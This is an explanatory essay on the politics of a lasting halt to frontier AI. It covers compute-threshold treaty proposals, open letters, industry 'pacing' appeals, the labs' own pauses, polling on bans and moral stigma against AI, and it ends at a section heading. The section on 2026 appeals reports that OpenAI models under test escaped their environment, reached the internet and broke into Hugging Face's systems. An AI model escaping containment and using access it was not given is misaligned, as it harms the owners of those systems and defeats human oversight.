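# Could a lasting ban on frontier AI development become politically likely?

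## What would count as a lasting halt on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training of their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of this work. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, politicians and employees of those companies have called for it to slow down or stop, mostly because they fear that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Their proposals range from a delay of months to a worldwide ban that might last decades.

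The training might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do, though definitions differ. It might also lead to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. Campaigners usually name superintelligence as the thing to prevent, but a halt would probably have to stop development earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would stop progress before AGI. The researchers, whose nonprofit has long warned about superintelligence, argue that an AGI able to do AI research might bring about superintelligence within months or a few years.

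Most proposals would restrict large training runs, and the chips and data centers used for them, because inspectors can find these. To train a model, a developer performs an enormous number of arithmetic operations on data to adjust the model's internal numbers. The total number of operations is the training compute, usually written as a power of ten; 10^24 operations is a trillion trillion. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so a compute threshold (an amount above which a rule applies) can serve as a rough stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check compliance with such a rule because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain, and because the chips' power consumption helps reveal where they are.

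Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, or the equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two models already in circulation when the team wrote, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much compute as the upper limit allows. The draft also restricts some research, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

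### Four kinds of halt

Campaigners and journalists use "pause," "moratorium" and "ban" almost interchangeably, for situations that differ a great deal in who can end them.

A company can stop its own training, and later restart it, without anyone else's agreement. Being able to stop alone largely explains why this is the only kind of halt that frontier AI has seen so far.

In a temporary legal pause, a legislature or regulator orders developers to stop until a set date or until they meet stated conditions, so stopping is no longer the company's choice. If the pause ends on a date, its supporters must win a second vote to keep it. A pause that ends on a condition, such as proof of safety, could last a very long time, because it continues until its opponents show that developers have met the condition.

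A permanent ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end, though a later legislature can repeal it.

Progress can also stall without a ban. Training might cost more than investors will pay, lawsuits might make each new model financially risky, or talented people might come to find the work shameful and leave the field. The usual comparison is American nuclear power, where building a plant stayed legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990. This kind of stagnation can look like a ban because new frontier models stop appearing, but it doesn't result from a political decision to stop, and a fall in chip prices could end it without a vote.

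### How long is lasting?

The standard for "lasting" comes from the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who in 2023 gave a chance of between 10% and 50% to what he called an indefinite pause. He described this as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable expiry, though they need not last forever.

The ten years refer to how long a restriction delays AGI, regardless of how long the law stays in force. Suppose AGI would spread in 2032 if governments did nothing. A restriction passed in 2028 would then have to hold it off until after 2042. But if AGI was never going to be possible before 2060, a ban that ran from 2028 to 2045 might have delayed nothing, despite lasting seventeen years. A ban might also delay nothing if it stays in force while developers train in secret or abroad. This standard is awkward to apply because nobody can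 observe when AGI would have come without the law, but it keeps the focus on whether a restriction works.

Barnett counted three routes to a lasting halt: an explicit prohibition, a temporary pause that governments keep extending, and regulation so strict that it amounts to a ban. Stagnation caused by cost or stigma doesn't count, since the delay doesn't come from law. Litigation is a borderline case. Lawsuits apply the law, but awarding damages case by case is not a decision to halt development, so litigation fits better under stagnation unless it leads a court or legislature to impose an actual prohibition.

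### What people have asked for since 2023

The demand for a halt reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on March 22 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. A week later Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total has since passed 31,000. The labs kept training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

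Two months after that, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement asked for no particular measure, which probably made it easier to sign. It did not directly lead to a halt, but it affected what a respectable person could say in public. The AI Safety Newsletter later described the next big appeal as building on it.

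The Future of Life Institute released that appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, on October 22, 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." Its odd coalition of supporters included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 134,000 people have now signed, by the institute's own count.

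One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as a demand for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Strictly, it calls for a pause, since it names conditions for lifting the ban. But neither condition has a date, and nobody has said who would decide whether scientists agree or the public has bought in. A law along these lines could easily meet Barnett's standard, whereas the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have needed repeated extensions to do so. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders brought the idea to Congress with a bill that would ban superintelligence outright.

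The appeals of 2026 came from people inside the industry, who asked for less. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A week later, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems themselves carry out. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they were requesting the means to slow this work, not an actual slowdown.

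The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not all agree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than a panic. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden" around it.

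Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave as reasons that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said he had seen little value in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, so the labs would not have known what to do with the extra months. He now thought even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he wrote that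 pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, but governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins," and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, interpreted the essay as an attempt to hold China back. There has been some progress on the first step. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, though Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access an employee has.

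In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) sketched legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and developers can build AI safely. A treaty that China demonstrably kept would answer only the first. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party, and suspects that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, the industry's support for pacing is a poor guide to how it would treat a ban. The companies might accept considerable oversight and still strongly oppose a ban.

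### The companies' own pauses

The nearest thing to a real halt so far came in the summer of 2026, when frontier companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company suspended runs of frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great.

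The pause ended when OpenAI judged that its new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the large run restarted on August 28. Four days later, the company announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. It released Astra with added protections that same week.

Anthropic's record is similar. The company once promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. In August, the company paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

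These episodes fall short of a lasting halt mainly because smaller-scale training continued throughout, no law was involved, and each company set its own conditions for restarting and then decided that it had met them. Two weeks is also only about 1/260 of ten years. The episodes show that a frontier company will accept a costly stop after a bad enough scare. They are weak evidence about whether it would accept a long one, because the employees' own letter describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

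### Has AGI already arrived?

Barnett's standard is about delaying advanced AI, so applying it requires some way to tell whether advanced AI is already here. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that on the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Others reject the label. If Astra is AGI, "AGI has not arrived by the mid-2030s" was already false in September 2026, and there is no point in asking how the politics of a ban would change over a long wait for AGI.

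Much of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Scher and colleagues define it as systems that perform at human level across all cognitive domains, so a model that falls short in even one domain doesn't qualify. Barnett allows a few gaps but adds a cost limit. He defines it as AI that can automate nearly all forms of human intellectual labor for less than $25 per hour of running time. A model that could do a chemist's job for $500 an hour would count as human-level at chemistry but would be too expensive to meet Barnett's definition.

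Barnett's test seems better for a question about politics, because voters and legislators are more likely to respond to what AI does to their work than to how a company describes its product. The test is also fairly hard to pass by accident. Two months after Astra's release, Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without needing people. Such limits only make sense if people still do an important part of AI research, a form of intellectual labor that the companies have been especially eager to automate.

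## What do people want done about AI development, and how firmly?

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said "too fast," 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Polls earlier in the year had similar results. In February, 63% of adults chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast.

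Someone who gives that answer might want safety tests, protection for workers, or an end to the training of bigger models. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but many policies could serve that goal. Pollsters have to ask about a halt directly to learn whether people want one, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

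### Two-thirds for a ban, very few for stopping

In early September, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Senator Sanders's bill, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and would permanently prohibit superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

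From September 16 to 18, YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and more wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. But very few thought AI should stop completely. Most believed the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, and they expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from it.

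In a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). This is close to the Data for Progress figure. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the open letters of 2023 and 2025, commissioned the survey.

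These results can all be accurate, partly because the questions were about different things. CBS News asked about AI in general, which includes the chatbots and office tools people already use. The Sanders bill concerns programs that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. A person can consistently want to keep the existing tools and prohibit such programs. The bill also includes the danger in its definition of what would be banned, and hardly anyone wants a program that resists being shut down. Some supporters may only be agreeing that uncontrollable AI is bad, without accepting that the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic has anything to do with it.

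The halt needed to enforce a ban on superintelligence would probably have to begin well before AI reached that level, so it would also block systems that many people expect to be useful. The halt therefore probably has less support than the ban itself.

Support also rises when a question includes conditions. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once developers had proven it safe. Someone who expects that proof within two years can give the same answer as someone who wants a prohibition for the rest of the century. The Data for Progress question paired a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and a voter who mainly wanted a federal regulator could reasonably support the package, so the 68% doesn't measure how many people want a permanent ban.

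### What happens when regulation is an option

People also tend to agree with a single proposal that sounds sensible, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. A pollster can reduce it by making respondents choose between two policies. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies AI regulation, did this in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results for the most advanced systems:

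| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Voters' support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. The proposed ban was fairly mild, barring systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe. The institute concludes that voters who chose it were mostly rejecting the absence of regulation.

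That seems right as far as it goes, but the standards option had an advantage because it described standards that would prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control. A respondent who took the description at face value would get the safety of a ban without giving up better AI. One of the main disagreements among experts is whether any standard can do this, and voters who came to doubt it might move back toward a ban.

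The institute saw a similar pattern with data centers. Given a choice between no local data center and one with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred none. That fell to 38% when the data center came with safety requirements and job protections. The ban was worded identically both times, so the 19-point fall came from the change in the alternative.

The order of questions can also affect the answers. People who have just answered several questions about losing control of AI will have that danger in mind when asked about a ban, while people who have been thinking about new medicines may be more reluctant to support one. A pollster would have to randomize the order to measure this effect.

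The institute's poll suggests that roughly a fifth of American voters would choose a halt over strict regulation, and that another two-fifths would accept one if the alternative was to do nothing. The first figure is the better guide to how many would insist on a halt, since a legislature considering one could nearly always pass safety standards instead. The share who would insist on a lasting ban is probably below a fifth, because the poll offered only a conditional pause. If Congress repeatedly fails to pass any standards, many people who would have been satisfied with regulation might support something much more drastic. Rules that voters found convincing, on the other hand, could remove most of the support for a ban.

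The institute recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, which are less reliable than random samples, and finished the survey a month before the Hugging Face attack. But the gap between 63% and 21% is far larger than the poll's margin of error of 4.2 points.

### Does support survive an objection?

Most respondents in a September 2023 poll rejected the usual objection to a halt, which is that China would pull ahead. YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, and Vox reports that a majority rejected all five versions of the argument. In one version, 67% agreed that the United States should restrict how powerful AI models can become even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed. TIME reported similar skepticism in a 2024 poll by the same institute.

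More recent polls are harder to reconcile. In a December 2025 Fox News survey, 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach to developing AI, and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, just under half of adults said competing with China on AI was highly important. Yet most people told CBS News that the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

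The same person could easily give all of these answers. "Careful" is an attractive word, and people can choose it without conceding that China will win. People also say yes when asked whether America should be ahead, because few see a reason it shouldn't be. Americans want both caution and a lead, but these questions don't measure which they would give up if they had to choose. Opponents of a ban would spend a campaign trying to convince them that they must.

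The same problem affects questions about slower progress. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) cites a Gallup finding that 80% of Americans want the government to prioritize AI safety even if that slows development. But slower development is hardly a drawback to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. A harder test would randomly assign only some respondents to hear about losses they would mind, such as a fall in their retirement savings or a delay in treating a disease.

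The evidence so far suggests that support holds up fairly well when the question is reworded or when people hear objections they already discount. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 58% to 61% of respondents said they would support a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the framing. Support falls much more when voters can choose a less drastic remedy. Opponents of a ban may therefore do better by promising strict safety rules than by warning about China.

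### Has support grown?

In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute reported 64% in 2025 and Data for Progress 68% in 2026, but the three polls asked such different questions that the five-point difference is very weak evidence of growing support.

Pew Research Center (2026) provides a better measure. Since 2021, it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, then rose to 52% by the summer of 2023. It has barely changed since, and was again 52% in June 2026. In that survey, 9% were more excited, half the share in 2021.

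Over those three years AI systems became much more capable and far more people used them, so neither progress nor familiarity seems to change the balance of opinion by itself. In February, before the attack on Hugging Face, Pew found that 63% thought AI was developing too fast. AP-NORC found 64% in late September, after the attack, which suggests that it didn't shift opinion much. The comparison is rough, though, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure.

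If most people already agree that AI is moving too fast, and that share is stable, growing agreement is unlikely to bring about a ban. It would be a larger change if the people who already agree started to care more.

### How much AI weighs in votes

Salience is how much an issue affects people's votes, as distinct from their stated opinions about it. AI had low salience in the November 2026 midterm elections, at least when pollsters made voters choose between issues.

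Few voters named AI as their top issue in polls during and after the 2026 midterm campaign. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found that 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts considered AI the top priority for Congress. In a July poll for the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% of voters named AI as the most important issue and 4% ranked it first or second, compared with 45% for the cost of living. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters after the election what had driven their choice, AI came last, at 1%, according to its founder, Brent Buchanan, who spoke at an event covered in Mills's *AI barely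 drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

AI looks more important when voters can rate each issue separately. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy and a little ahead of climate. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list in October. Cato notes that AI and data centers ranked tenth of Gallup's 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

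The largest survey of people who voted was the AP Voter Poll, with more than 100,000 respondents. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about 6 in 10 voters thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, and about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote. Cato reports that 53% to 57% of voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

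Cato opposes bans on AI and data centers and has a reason to stress how little AI mattered, but surveys by pollsters with different politics also suggest that it mattered little. The figures above 50% are weaker evidence of AI's importance to voters than they seem, because voters can rate many issues as important without choosing between them. About 9 in 10 in the AP Voter Poll said that the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. Asking voters to pick a single issue is closer to what happens in an election, where someone who wants a ban on superintelligence may have to vote for a candidate who disagrees with them about prices or immigration, and very few seem ready to do that.

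Members of Congress also seem to have thought that AI would not be a top issue for voters. In a spring survey of senior congressional staff for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, and staff from the two parties barely differed.

Data centers are the exception. In Pew Research Center's election survey, 61% of voters said they disliked political leaders who supported building data centers nearby, and 8% said they liked such leaders. Voters sided against data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" and wondered why anyone needed more of them, since their GPS and Netflix already worked.

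Some opponents of data centers probably support a halt to AI development, but their opposition alone doesn't show that they do. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School argues that broader anxiety about AI affects how people see data centers. But voters also complained about electricity bills and water, and a company can address those complaints by moving its data center to another county, or to Malaysia, without training any less. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who weren't angry about any particular thing AI had done. They felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. This kind of anger could turn into support for a ban, but so far it has been directed at local data centers, which are a much easier target.

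Some polls suggest that the issue could grow. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. But people are poor judges of what will matter to other voters, and these respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs or higher electricity prices.

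For now, the issue's low salience lets politicians either ignore majority opinion or support restrictions without losing many votes. It also means that most people have never had to defend their opinion of a ban, so a long public fight over one could change their minds in either direction.

### Age and party

Republicans and Democrats mostly agree about what should happen. The Sanders bill had the support of 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans and Democrats were one point apart on whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

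Democrats and Republicans differ more on the speed of AI development, and the difference may be growing. In a YouGov poll at the turn of May and June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. President Trump had come out against a slowdown earlier that month, and voters often follow their party's leader on subjects they haven't thought much about. Two polls by different organizations can't establish that Republicans followed Trump on this. If they did, a ban could lose much of its Republican support simply because it had become associated with Democrats.

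AI also matters more to Democratic voters than to Republican voters. In Pew Research Center's survey, 54% of those backing Democratic candidates said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. Even so, about 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI.

Good polls give conflicting results on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the share more concerned than excited rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. YouGov found a smaller difference in the same direction, with adults under 45 more likely to think that AI was moving at the right pace. But AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Fox News found voters under 30 more likely than those over 65 to favor slower development. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg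 Public Policy Center (2026), 53% of adults under 30 gave a negative answer about AI, compared with 32% of those 65 and over.

One possible explanation is that the age groups worry about different things. Younger people have careers ahead of them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 7 in 10 people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and it describes the youngest adults as the most pessimistic about this. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who had the same fear. Older people may be reacting more to an unfamiliar technology. The samples could also explain the difference, since the institute's age groups contained only a few hundred people each, all from opt-in panels.

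If young people are more hostile to AI than older people and stay that way, support for a ban should grow over a decade or two as they replace them in the electorate, which could help a ban last. The present evidence is too mixed to count on this.

### Other countries

An international halt would need political support in countries where people feel quite differently about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in the spring of 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The median across all 25 countries was 34%, and the figure in South Korea was only 16%. In 2024, the market research company Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, and 80% in Indonesia, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

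Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and neither asked about a halt. The Ipsos samples in China and Indonesia also came from online panels, whose members tend to be more urban, educated and prosperous than the population and may have the most to gain from AI. People can like AI products and still want to prohibit superintelligence, as the American polls suggest. Given these results, a campaign built on dislike of AI would probably win little support outside the richer Western countries, and one built on a narrow fear of losing control would probably win more.

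Polls in China are also hard to interpret because the government treats leadership in AI as a national goal, and a respondent who calls for a halt is criticizing official policy to a stranger. Surveys there can probably show whether people enjoy using AI, whether they worry about their jobs, and how these attitudes vary between cities or change from year to year. They are much less informative about whether people would accept a ban. High enthusiasm might reflect what people think, what they believe is safe to say, or what they have heard from state media. In the last two cases, stated opinion could change quickly if Beijing decided to support a halt. China's position depends mainly on what its leaders want, whereas an American president who signed a treaty would have to worry about the next election.

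## Could building advanced AI become morally unacceptable?

Most people who think AI is moving too fast treat it as one worry among many. They might care much more if they came to see building advanced AI as wrong, the way most people now see child labor, because people give up moral convictions less readily than preferences. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that a moral backlash strong enough to delay AGI was fairly likely by 2043. He thought it could slow AI more than a formal moratorium would.

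### From outrage to a shortage of researchers

Miller began with harms that are easy to picture. AI could take people's jobs, perhaps starting with lawyers, accountants and programmers, who are educated, politically active and, once unemployed, free to organize. Companies could sell erotic chatbots that imitate someone's neighbors or co-workers, and terrorists and stalkers could use AI to kill. Miller thought films such as *The Terminator* had already prepared the public for such stories, so a scandal would only have to link an old fear to a real product.

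As the scandals accumulate, people stop treating them as separate problems and start seeing anyone who builds AI as evil. Moral disgust tends to spread by association, so the stigma reaches the investors, banks, law firms and chip suppliers that deal with AI companies. Researchers' families are ashamed of them, and many researchers move to computer games or cybersecurity, where the pay is also good. A large company might sell its AI division to protect its share price. By then governments can legislate against AI development fairly easily, as Miller believes they did against chemical weapons and human cloning once the public found them repugnant.

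Of these effects, only the legislation would meet Barnett's standard for a lasting halt. Stigma matters mainly because it might help to pass a ban and make it hard to repeal. Miller gives the reverse example of cannabis, which American states legalized as the stigma faded.

One objection is that the same argument would have predicted a ban on the internet, which spread pornography and fraud on an enormous scale. People kept it because it was so useful, and AGI might be more useful still. Miller replies that stigma also changes what people believe about benefits. He claims that intelligence research and behavior genetics also promised a great deal until political condemnation crushed them. But behavior genetics is a poor example, because stigma made it controversial without stopping it. Geneticists now run studies of educational attainment with more than a million participants.

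### Do people think AI is wrong, or just dislike it?

By the spring of 2026, outrage at AI was easy to find. Graduating students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, when he mentioned AI. Fast Company's *The AI backlash is a danger for every brand now* reports that audiences booed AI at several graduation speeches in the same week, and quotes a polling researcher who doubted ever having seen "something intensify this quickly."

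But anger at AI companies isn't necessarily a moral judgment about AI. *The PR Backlash to Big Tech's Villain Era* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun on "AI populism," the view that AI is a project out-of-touch billionaires are forcing on everyone else. AI populists don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them. Some might accept the same technology if the public owned it or shared in the profits, which they would be unlikely to do if they considered it evil.

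*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of studies by de Mello and colleagues, provides better evidence of moral opposition. Most of the people who opposed AI said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial, which is one sign of a moral conviction. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the team's summary of another study, which covered 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The headlines moralized AI even more than genetically modified food or vaccines, and this moralization rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

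People who say nothing would change their mind about AI may not act that way. For a later version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers therefore went back to earlier participants after 75 and 573 days and gave them a task in which AI would help them. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation (a measure of how far people typically are from the average) by which they had scored higher on moralization. Some of this difference could come from lack of practice, if people who disapprove of AI also know less about how to use it. Still, the result suggests that their stated objections are sincere.

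Most participants, however, didn't oppose using AI, and Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, has called the moral opponents "a minority despite how loud they are." The studies also measured attitudes to using AI, whereas Miller needs people to condemn those who build it. People who object to using AI may not condemn its builders, just as many vegetarians refuse meat without shunning farmers.

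Moral condemnation might spread faster if it suited an existing community, as opposition to abortion suited many churches. Opposition to AI doesn't seem to have such a community yet. *Conditional Values* (2026) groups people by their broader beliefs about things like fairness and moral order, and every group contains both supporters and critics of AI.

### Churches, unions and the two parties

The most prominent religious statement on AI so far calls for tighter control of the technology, which is well short of a taboo. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a letter that carries great authority among Catholics, to AI and called on the world to "disarm" it. According to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), he wants to free AI from military and economic interests, regulate the companies more strictly and involve ordinary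 people in decisions. But in the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he denies that technology is "inherently evil" and writes that disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology" (quoted in *‘AI needs to be disarmed’*, 2026).

Miller imagined priests shunning AI researchers, but the speakers at the encyclical's launch included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Church had by then been talking to technology executives for nearly a decade (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). The encyclical could still help a campaign for a halt, because the word "disarm" likens AI to weapons that governments have limited by treaty. Cusimano Love has already presented it that way to arms-control specialists in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026).

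Unions and artists have mostly asked for control over how employers use AI. The contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 let studios use AI but barred them from requiring writers to use it. When a production company promoted an AI-generated actress called Tilly Norwood in 2025, the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected that her makers had used performers' work without permission or payment. A licensing deal could settle that complaint, though the union had others. Workers who mainly want consent, pay or job security may join a campaign against AI companies and then leave when the companies offer good terms.

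Opposition to advanced AI crosses party lines. Steve Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence alongside people who would normally avoid him, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The growing AI backlash*, thinks the issue is splitting both American parties. Such a broad alliance makes it harder for either party to dismiss a ban as the other side's idea. But its members don't share a moral view of AI, so they could easily disagree about what to prohibit.

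### Has stigma cost the companies anything?

Researchers don't yet seem to have measured whether stigma has reduced recruitment or investment in frontier AI. There are only weak signs that it has.

Some researchers have quit in protest. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. But Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that it had neglected safety, joined Anthropic the same month. Researchers who object to one company's conduct can stay in the field by moving to a competitor that seems more careful. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing were worried about their work, but most were still doing it.

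Programmers feel some of the pressure that Miller described. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) writes that her friends and communities have been "bitterly divided" over AI for months. She shares many of the critics' moral objections but thinks they can't boycott AI out of existence. In *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI*, Dash (2026) also sympathizes with the critics and points out that they have far less money and power than the companies they oppose.

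Some consumer brands now advertise that they avoid AI. The radio company iHeartMedia uses the slogan "Guaranteed Human," and the clothing brand Aerie has promised not to use AI-generated images. These companies have found that some customers dislike AI in advertising and music. Their promises don't deprive OpenAI of anything it needs to train a model. A chip manufacturer could do that by refusing to sell to OpenAI, but it would have much more to lose than these brands do.

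Stigma is also unlikely to leave AI companies short of money. When some investors refuse to hold tobacco shares, others can buy them more cheaply. Miller expects people who invest in a stigmatized AI industry to lose money, but that would happen only if the stigma reduced the industry's profits as well as its respectability. Google can also pay for research from its advertising revenue, without raising money from new investors.

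### How a norm spreads between governments

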